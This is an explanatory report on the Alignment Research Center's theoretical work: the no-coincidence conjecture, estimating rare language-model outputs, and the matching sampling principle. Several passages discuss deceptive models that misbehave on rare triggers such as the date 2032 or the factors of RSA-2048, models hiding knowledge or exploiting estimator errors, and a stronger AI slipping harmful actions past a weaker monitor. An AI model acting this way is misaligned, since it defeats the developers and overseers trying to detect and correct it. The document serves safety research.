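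Any refutation of the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that if NP equals coNP, V can check certificates for P, and the conjecture is true. (This assumes, as ARC does, that fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have P.) A proof that NP and coNP differ would also settle a much more famous problem by showing that P ≠ NP, where P now means the class of questions that a fast algorithm can answer without a certificate.

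*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) explains that researchers posed the P versus NP problem in 1971 and have since proved that three barriers rule out whole families of techniques for solving it. Techniques that cannot prove P ≠ NP cannot refute ARC's conjecture either. In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that computer scientists had considered this a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

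P versus NP was still publicly unsolved on 28 November, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about results too dangerous to publish. A valid refutation of ARC's conjecture would have solved P versus NP, so none can have been published by then. No proof of the conjecture appears to have been published either.

A proof that P = NP would make the conjecture trivial. V could quickly decide whether a circuit has the property without using π, so the conjecture would be true whether or not circuits have explanations.

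### Reasons for doubting the conjecture

Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors, but he did not report their reasons, so this is fairly weak evidence. Shared expectations in the field are also open to challenge. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that solving the hardest satisfiability problems takes exponential time.

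One critic in the comments gave more specific reasons for doubting the general principle. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before they break. For example, a standard formula overestimates the number of primes below x for every x that anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it gives an underestimate for some larger x. Gödel's speed-up theorem also shows that for some statements, the shortest proof in a given formal system is astronomically longer than the shortest proof in a stronger system. The critic thought it would be an enormous coincidence if these two things never combined to produce a striking pattern with no reason that anyone could write down.

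Hilton answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument and need not be a proof, and that the conjecture includes no proof system. V only has to distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones. The critic replied that any system of heuristic arguments must have blind spots, just as formal systems do.

This reply damages the circuit version less than the general principle. Anyone who thinks that NP and coNP differ, as ARC's researchers do, already accepts that some circuits have P without a short proof of it. Such circuits would refute the conjecture only if V also cannot tell them from random ones, and the critic gave no reason to expect that. The circuits C′ may have no short proofs, but V can recognise them by running them once. Gödel's method of constructing a self-referential statement doesn't carry over directly either, because a circuit would have to contain a simulation of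 V running on that same circuit, and V may need more steps than the circuit has gates.

The critic also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that often the only way to find out what a simple program will do is to run it. If so, most mathematical facts have no explanation beyond the computation that confirms them, and the no-coincidence principle would seem right only because mathematicians study unusually orderly objects, such as π. The critic agreed that π is probably normal but expected the principle to fail for messier objects. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, so the critic saw no way to separate the orderly cases from the arbitrary ones except by mathematical taste.

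ARC replied with its rule that a fact needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to have occurred anywhere by chance. The same rule answers the worry that, among infinitely many circuits, at least one is bound to have the property by chance. The expected number of such circuits shrinks so fast with size that the total for all sizes from n = 20 onwards is only about 10^(−385,779). But these figures depend on the assumption that a circuit without recognisable structure behaves like a random permutation, which somebody who believes in irreducibility might reject.

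Experiments have so far done little to settle the conjecture. ARC found obvious structure in small circuits with P, but Neyman acknowledged that this leaves the question open for large circuits, and that ARC's confidence about those rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle.

Small circuits are also a poor test because vast numbers of them should have P by chance. For n = 3, a random permutation of the 512 possible strings has P with probability about 1 in 10,000, and ARC's definition allows more than 10^124 circuits of that size. The conjecture can hold at this size only because V has time to check every relevant input. By ARC's calculation, the principle starts to predict a reason for every case at about n = 17. At that size, circuits with P are too rare to find by drawing circuits at random.

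### Raising the percentage

In a March 2025 post, De Bona asks whether the exact 99% figure matters. He shows how to turn a verifier that meets the 99% requirement into one that meets a stricter requirement. Let V be the original verifier, and call a circuit a false pass if it lacks P but some string makes V accept it. At most 1% of the circuits without P are false passes.

1. Every false pass has a short certificate, consisting of an input that shows it lacks P and a string that makes V accept it. Whether a circuit is a false pass is therefore an NP question.
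2. Whether a circuit lacks P is one of the hardest questions in NP. A fast translation f therefore exists that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false pass.
3. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts C with one string and f(C) with another.
4. If C has P, it is not a false pass, so f(C) also has P. V accepts both, and so the new verifier accepts C.
5. If C is a false pass, f(C) lacks P. The new verifier then rejects C unless f(C) is itself a false pass.

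The improvement comes from the last step, which requires an assumption that De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity: one can choose the translation so that, among the translated circuits that lack P, at least some fixed share δ are not false passes. Each round then multiplies the share of false passes by at most 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, 88 rounds are enough to reduce that share from one in a hundred to one in a million. V's running time would still be polynomial, but it could become absurdly long. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the bound on V's running time, and 88 rounds multiply the exponent by about 3 × 10^26.

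The assumption is doubtful. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* concedes that false passes might always translate into other false passes. De Bona suggested that translating through satisfiability (whether any input makes a circuit output 1) would probably remove the structure that causes them. ARC's conversion from satisfiability does not remove it, because every circuit it produces leaves 2n bits unchanged. A verifier that accepts all circuits of that form would accept f(C) whatever C was, so the new verifier would be no better than the old one. De Bona's suggestion requires a translation whose results look random to V, and nobody has supplied one.

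Hilton did not see why the assumption should hold. He still found the amplified conjecture plausible, because it allows the resources V uses to grow exponentially as the permitted share of errors shrinks. A proof that the original conjecture implies it would therefore not make him much less confident in the principle. De Bona was inclined to think the original conjecture is false.

In the same discussion, De Bona mentioned a stronger assumption under which V's running time might grow only with the logarithm of one over the error share. Another ARC researcher pointed out that there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so one could then make the permitted share smaller than one circuit's share. That would leave no errors and make this stricter version of the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP again. The researcher thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily. De Bona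 replied that the bound also required the translations not to slow down from one round to the next, which he admitted was optimistic.

### Theorems about random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture for neural networks fails as worded because the property it uses is too common. Their paper also contains theorems about when random networks behave like random functions. These theorems matter for any repaired version, which would need its property to be rare.

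The proof tracks the correlation k between a network's responses to two different inputs as the signal passes through the layers. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the random weights so that the typical size of a response stays constant. Each layer then changes k to c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …, where the coefficients depend only on the activation function, are never negative, and add up to 1. c₀ is the square of the function's average over a bell curve, divided by the average of the function's square.

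If the activation function averages to zero, c₀ is zero and uncorrelated responses stay uncorrelated. Other correlations then shrink exponentially with depth, according to the theorem, if the function is nonlinear and neither input is a multiple of the other. If the average is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value. For ReLU, c₀ is 1/π, so the correlation between two initially uncorrelated responses is about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU's output prevents this by making the average zero.

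In wide enough networks, the outputs for any fixed set of inputs are close to independent draws from a bell curve, but the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth. In a network whose depth is proportional to log n, as in Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture, the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of n. In random reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially, which Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge as an advantage of ARC's version of the conjecture.

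The theorem also does not cover all the inputs in their conjecture, which include both x and −x for every x. A tanh network without bias terms gives exactly opposite outputs for the two. This does not change the estimate that about 37 per cent of random networks have the property as worded. The slow decline in dependence is a bigger obstacle to a repaired version, which might require that the first n/2 outputs never all be negative. Any one input would violate this with probability 2^(−n/2), or about 10^(−15) for n = 100. An error that shrinks only as a power of n is far too large to establish anything about such small probabilities.

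Dunbar and Aaronson write that if ARC's conjecture were false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models contain them. But the conjecture would fail if every suitable V missed some circuits with P, even if those circuits were too rare for any training process to produce.

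## Estimating the probability of rare language-model outputs

ARC's researchers have also worked on a worst-case goal without stating a conjecture. They scored several methods on how well they estimated a quantity with a definite value, the probability that a model produces some unwanted kind of output. They call this task low probability estimation because the outputs are too rare to show up in random samples.

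The formal problem has three ingredients:

- an input distribution D, such as a rule for generating random prompts;
- a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x);
- a yes-or-no property C of outputs, where C(M(x)) = 1 means yes.

The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D, using a limited amount of computation.

The obvious method is to run the model on many random inputs and count how often it produces the unwanted output. Suppose developers can do 10,000 runs. If the true probability is one in 100,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that they see no cases. If it is one in a trillion, they will almost certainly see none. Seeing none therefore barely helps to distinguish the two cases. Yet over a billion uses, the first model would produce the unwanted output about 10,000 times, while the second would probably never produce it.

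### What the estimates are for

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains the intended use with an imaginary AI that suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm. Here C is a catastrophe detector, a program that labels an output as catastrophic or not. Developers can use it during training, but checking every output after release would cost too much.

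The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model on those inputs. This doesn't help if the red team can't find such inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. The red team could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but the model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

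With a good estimator, the red team would not need to get every detail right. It could randomise the president's name and anything else it cannot guess, so that a tiny share of the resulting inputs would be convincing. The estimator might find that three neurons each respond to one detail and that the model misbehaves if all three fire. It could then estimate how often all three fire, even if nobody has found an input that makes them do so. Developers would train the model to lower this estimate, or select a model with a low estimate.

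ARC does not think the estimates need to be very accurate for this purpose. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model would hardly ever take one by accident. A deceptive model would take them deliberately, and would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. ARC also liked the problem's "relatively objective success criteria". The target is a number, whereas ARC's earlier work on the vault had no mathematical definition of whether the diamond was safe.

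### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the problem experimentally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. For each input, a model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest score.

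The unwanted event was that the model output a particular token. Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words in random order. In each distribution, the tokens were independent of one another. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, usually 256 of them for each model and distribution.

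Each estimation method had a budget of 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would produce a one-in-a-billion token about 0.00007 times on average. To avoid tailoring the methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on four of the distributions and ran only the final versions on the other four.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the target token more likely, then correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each draw of it counts as one thousandth of a sample.

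- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to estimate how much each possible input token would raise the target's logit. It makes the helpful tokens more likely, but still chooses each position independently.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. It can therefore find combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for jailbreaking chatbots.

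The other two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. They measure the model's activations on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from these to estimate the probability of the rare event.

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** comes from ARC's idea of presuming independence. It records the model's last internal vector for each of n inputs and splits every vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each first part with each second part, which gives n² artificial vectors, and calculates the share that would produce the target.
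- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)**, a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would close.

QLD can detect events that never occur in its sample. Suppose a token appears only when both parts of the vector are unusually large. The sample may contain some vectors with a large first part and others with a large second part, but none with both. Recombining the parts produces the missing vectors. If the two parts contribute equally and are independent, QLD needs only about 32,000 runs to detect a one-in-a-billion event. But the parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, in which case the estimate is biased.

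### Scores and ranking

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio p/q, so very rare tokens count as much as more common ones. The loss is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate.

An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with the formula ax^c + b, where x is the original estimate, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. They scored each token with a formula fitted to the other tokens. GLD had a similar formula. To represent random sampling, they used the best constant estimate, since sampling would return zero for nearly every token and the formula would turn all those zeros into the same number.

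The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and QLD beat the constant guess. QLD came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish text. Even the best method was not very accurate. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to overestimating every probability by a factor of 11, or underestimating every one by a factor of 3.8.

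With many more samples, QLD improved for a while and then levelled off, but it still performed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that QLD's main weakness was its assumption that the two parts of the vector are independent.

The comparison understated one advantage of QLD, which can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 tokens. The importance sampling methods need new runs for each token, or about 16.8 million in total. If they had been limited to 65,536 runs across all the tokens, they would have had 256 runs per token.

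The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still prefers methods that do not have to find an input producing the rare output. If developers train a model to lower an importance sampling estimate, they in effect train it on the bad cases that the search found, which is adversarial training. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that gives a chosen hash, but one can easily estimate how often that hash appears by treating the outputs as random.

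Wu and Hilton knew the true probabilities only because each target token had turned up in 4.3 billion random runs, so the benchmark contains only events that a large random search can find. ARC's method was worse at estimating the probabilities of these events, but the results don't show which approach would do better on the events that ARC is most worried about, which no search can find.

### A new method and a different loss

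Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They objected to the fitted formula because it corrects a method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They instead proposed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user adjust how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

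They also introduced a method called GA-AMLS, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with many artificial versions of the model's last internal vector, drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones.
2. Measure how close each vector comes to producing the target token.
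3. Discard those that fall below a threshold, copy the survivors, and move the copies around at random without letting them drop below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the vectors produce the target.
5. Multiply together the fractions that survived each step.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods, including importance sampling, on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. But QLD beat GA-AMLS under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates much more heavily, because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling did poorly because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Parulekar and Liu did not correct those zeros.

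The best method depends on how bad it is to miss a danger compared with raising a false alarm. The mathematics of the task does not settle this, because it depends on how developers will use the estimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing a model for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates the probability.

The benchmark's true probabilities are also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is about 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu found that this was much smaller than the methods' typical errors, though it affects scores for the rarest tokens. They present their estimates as evidence to combine with other checks, not as a safety guarantee. Some of the artificial vectors may not correspond to any possible input, and nobody has tested the method on models of modern size.

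Other researchers have moved to more realistic outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling from altered versions of a model that are more likely to answer harmfully to estimate how often the original model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question many times. ARC has instead moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it can prove that some estimators beat sampling.

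### The detector and the distribution

An accurate estimator would still need somebody to supply C and D. In the benchmark, C is trivial because it only checks for one token, and Wu and Hilton pointed out that developers worried about a single token could just block it. They suggested that formal properties can be much richer. For example, we could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code has bugs, ends its answer with "YES". The probability of this formal proxy is well defined, but GPT-4 may be wrong about the code, so even a perfect estimate would give the rate at which GPT-4 reports bugs, which may differ from the rate at which the code has them.

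The same problem is more serious for catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center wrote in 2024 that it did not know how to build a suitable detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI check each suggested action. The weaker AI would get extra time, could question the stronger AI, and would be told to flag anything it does not understand. The stronger AI could still appear safe while taking a harmful action that the weaker one has no chance of recognising. The weaker AI may also raise enough false alarms to hide the rare real ones.

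ARC answers that the detector can be quite poor as long as it occasionally catches each kind of catastrophe. A reply from ARC's side in the comments under *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. The estimator would then have to detect an even smaller probability, but it is designed to detect small probabilities. ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying a catastrophe, so it gave the detector less priority. Its plan for improving the detector relies on mechanistic anomaly detection, which is still informal.

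David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who contributed to the theory behind the experiment, is more worried about D. He set out his objections in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, which ARC recommended to its readers. He distinguishes between using the estimates to predict how often a model will misbehave and using them to give developers a number to reduce in training.

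The estimate can serve as a prediction only if D matches the inputs that users will send. Matolcsi imagines an AI that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, they coincide in two prompts per 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The correct figure depends on how people write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

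ARC replies that an estimator need not use information the model hasn't learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, a good explanation of the model should include this. Otherwise, the estimator can ignore it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it makes the estimates much less useful in practice. A model usually hasn't learned how often users will provoke it into misbehaving, so developers could not learn this from an estimator limited to the same information.

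In the second use, an attacker, human or AI, looks for distributions that give a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and developers train the model to lower the estimate. This does not require realistic frequencies. Matolcsi thinks that this use is promising and that even much simpler tools could be useful. But he expects the attacker's job to be very hard, because the attacker must describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and must guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it. Training could also teach the model to exploit errors in the estimator, which would lower the estimate without reducing the danger.

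Some triggers may be too rare for probability estimates to help, whatever distribution people construct. Matolcsi takes an example from Christiano, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, so fakes wouldn't fool it. A randomly chosen prime of the right length has a probability of about 10^(−305) of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to distinguish from the noise in training.

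Hilton's talk gives a partial answer. People may be able to describe a distribution that they can't sample from. For instance, they could specify "inputs whose hash begins with many zeros", and an estimator could in principle analyze those inputs without finding any. The same approach could cover inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, but someone would have to think of that trigger first. Shah raised the same objection to Christiano's original method. ARC accepts that the methods it has described would miss some deceptive models for this reason. It hopes that later versions could use any information the AI itself has about the inputs it will meet.

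The presumption of independence can also produce badly wrong estimates in these cases. One commenter imagined an AI that runs several checks before concluding that someone has factored RSA-2048. If there are ten checks and each passes one time in 100, multiplying gives a probability of 10^(−20) that all ten pass. But a real factorization would make all of them pass, so the true probability could be as high as one in 100. The estimator has to account for this common cause. A respondent from ARC's side agreed, and added that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped".

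ARC had found a similar fault in one of its own proposals, which passes an approximate description of the numbers in a network from each layer to the next. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. If the description passed to the second layer doesn't include how the first answer was computed, the estimator treats the answers as independent coin tosses and predicts a match only half the time.

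### How good an estimate has to be

Wu and Hilton's scores rank the methods but do not establish what score would be good enough. A loss of zero would be perfect, but ARC accepts that no efficient method is likely to achieve it in general, because estimating such probabilities accurately is NP-hard. A standard for success therefore has to allow some loss, and someone has to decide how much.

ARC proposes that an estimate should be competitive with the AI system or with the process that trained it. Its example is a model that acts catastrophically whenever the input satisfies a certain logical formula. Each clause of the formula requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and a random input satisfies a typical clause with probability 7/8. For 100 clauses, presuming that the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. If someone chose the formula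 at random, this estimate is sensible even though nobody may be able to calculate the true probability.

If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. But training would have found the formula with a limited amount of computation. ARC hopes to run a parallel process that uses a similar amount of computation, updates the estimate for everything that training selected, and keeps treating the rest as random.

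Matolcsi objects that ARC never made this standard precise. After a year there, he still could not explain what it would mean for an estimator to "know" as much as the training process does. As a test, he asks how likely ChatGPT is to respond to ten random words with at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. ChatGPT could reach such an ending in a great many unlikely ways, and he sees no reliable way to add up their probabilities. He also cannot say what the training process "knows" about the total.

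Matolcsi finds another reading of the standard much clearer. A model that is waiting for a signal to act against people may have its own estimate of how likely that signal is, and developers could try to extract that estimate. But the model would want to hide it, so developers would again face the problem of the vault, which is how to get a model to reveal what it knows. The estimate would also come from the model's reasoning on a single occasion, so Matolcsi does not see how it would help to track probabilities across a whole distribution of inputs. ARC agrees that the two problems are closely related.

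## The matching sampling principle and the undefined word "mechanistic"

There was a similar gap in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on heuristic estimators, which turn arguments about a quantity into a best guess. For several years ARC could list properties that a good estimator should have, but it had no benchmark for calling a method good enough, as one of its researchers acknowledged in the 2025 post *Competing with sampling*. The post proposed the matching sampling principle as a benchmark. It requires an estimator to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not defined.

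### Properties of a good estimator

Four of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2022 are exact. If a quantity is a constant, the estimator should return that constant. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. Once someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate should not fall below zero, whatever other arguments follow. Repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate.

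They deliberately did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that requirement may seem obvious. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator's initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate.

To test a candidate estimator, they proposed collecting informal arguments like the one about twin primes. It should reach the accepted answer and keep it even when someone adds misleading arguments. An estimator could pass any published list if its designers wrote the answers into its code, so they planned to keep a large private set of examples. People would still have to choose examples whose accepted answers they trusted, because the paper does not define a misleading argument.

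In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a stricter property, based on the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

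Before reading the first proof, the estimator should not be able to predict whether the proof will raise or lower its estimate. If it could, it should have changed the estimate already. The paper calls this property iterated estimation and writes it as G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of that set. A stronger property, error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate based on the same arguments should help predict the error.

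An estimator could trivially satisfy the equation for iterated estimation by checking whether its input is one of its own later estimates and, if so, returning its current one. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether the other properties would rule this out. The equation is also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

They therefore tried accuracy instead, which requires the errors to average zero over some chosen distribution of problems. This caused problems in simple cases. In one, they proved that finding the right weighted sum of two estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In another, the accurate combination of three estimates of a permanent was sometimes negative for tables with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. The choice of distribution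 also seemed arbitrary. They concluded that all their attempts at an additional property "seem inadequate in their current forms".

### Competing with random sampling

The matching sampling principle compares an estimator's results with those of a rival method, rather than specifying how the estimator should respond to each argument. Hilton presented it in his 2025 talk as a theoretical expression of ARC's hopes for low probability estimation.

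Let M be an architecture, meaning the general design of a network, and let θ be the numbers that training sets. Together they give a network M_θ that turns n random bits into a number. In the intended use, M_θ also includes the catastrophe detector, so its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. The first version of the principle in the Alignment Research Center's post says that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

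1. G runs in at most a constant multiple of the time that M_θ takes to process 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ's output.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. If we average the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is exactly ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, G must finish in about the time that 10,000 runs of the network take. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, and G's estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

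ARC believes the principle because, again, of the no-coincidence idea. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits. A simple calculation that treats its gates as independent predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 per cent of the time, a gap too large to be chance. Sampling can detect this gap with about 10,000 inputs, so G needs a way to find it too.

One possible cause is that different gates share inputs. For example, "(a and b) and (b and c)" is true with probability 1/8 on random inputs, but treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. Given an explanation that includes the shared input, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

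Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and that the circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and G can use its time to run the circuit on every combination.

This second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G has time for 512 combinations, it has to presume that the others split evenly, and its estimate is typically off by about 1.1 percentage points. Sampling with 512 inputs is typically off by about 2.2 points, so G is better, but not dramatically. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling for every θ will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have much more structure to exploit. That hope is the practical reason for the principle, but it is not part of the principle itself, so proving the principle would not establish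 it.

### An explanation that contains the answer

The first version has a loophole because the first two conditions allow π to be just the network's average output, which G can then copy. G takes almost no time and makes no error, but π doesn't describe anything about the network's structure. ARC found this problem itself and repaired it in the same post.

The repair relies on the idea that an estimator capturing a network's structure should be accurate on many questions about it. The network's input now has two parts, a context c and the remaining bits x. The choice of π is fixed before c is drawn at random. G receives both π and c and must estimate the network's average output over all x for that c. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance.

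An explanation π could still list the answer for every context if there were only a few. With 64-bit contexts there are about 18 billion billion answers, far too many for a string about as long as the network's parameters. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because a context c could be a program that the network runs. Since π cannot depend on c, requiring accuracy on every context would force G to analyse the hardest possible program without any help.

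This is the version ARC endorses, but it requires only that a good explanation exist, which doesn't help developers who cannot find it. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits into the parameters θ. Every T must have an explaining algorithm E that turns the same random bits into π, in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error limit now applies on average over these random bits as well as over contexts.

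E can in effect monitor training and record structure as it appears. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues from cryptography that this is necessary. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Winer argues that if someone scrambled a network in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but E would have recorded the structure before it was hidden. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

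G need not be able to check that π is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can detect this but may have no short way to prove it, so π contains the claim without a proof and G has to use it unchecked. The Alignment Research Center accepts this. It considered requiring explanations that G can check, but G's running time might then increase by a factor of the length of θ, which would probably be impractical for real networks.

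In a third version, G gets no explanation and has to match sampling only on average over random networks. Winer's overview states the principle in this form. ARC has the most results for this version, including the one for wide networks with random weights in its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

The version without explanations becomes much more ambitious if random programs replace random networks. Suppose c is a random program that stops after at most a million steps. G's average error has to shrink towards zero as G gets more time. Every program has some chance of being chosen, so G's estimates must eventually converge to the right answer for all of them, including the few with elaborate structure. G would probably have to search for that structure itself. ARC's post describes this claim as "arguably bold".

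### A hundred outputs of 1

The third condition is meant to exclude estimators that generalize from examples. ARC illustrates it with a network that takes n bits. Suppose π contains only a rough calculation suggesting that the average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would return 1, but ARC wants G to return 100/2ⁿ.

The average is the sum of all 2ⁿ outputs divided by 2ⁿ. The 100 known outputs add 100 to the sum. There is no structural reason to change G's estimate of 0 for the rest, so its estimate of the average is 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20.

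If the network always outputs 1, 0.0001 is a terrible estimate, and anyone who had seen the 100 outputs would do better to guess 1. Christiano and colleagues had already conceded in 2022 that samples like these can be much more convincing than a heuristic argument. They objected that sampling shows only that there is some reason for the pattern, not what the reason is.

G's poor estimate does not contradict the principle, because we can choose a better π, and the principle implies that one exists. A network that always outputs 1 has zero variance, so sampling makes no error, and under the principle G's estimate must also be exact. There must therefore be a short explanation from which G can determine that the output is always 1. ARC believes such an explanation exists, for the same reason it believes the no-coincidence conjecture.

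### Counting prime factors

Winer's example uses the Liouville function, λ. For a whole number i, λ(i) is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 of these numbers and find 480 values of 1 and 520 of −1, which add up to −40. A sampling method divides by 1,000 and returns −0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from the presumption that λ is 1 about half the time and that its values for different numbers are uncorrelated. Its initial estimate is 0, and the 1,000 known values don't change its estimate for the others, so it divides −40 by 2³⁰ and returns about −0.00000004.

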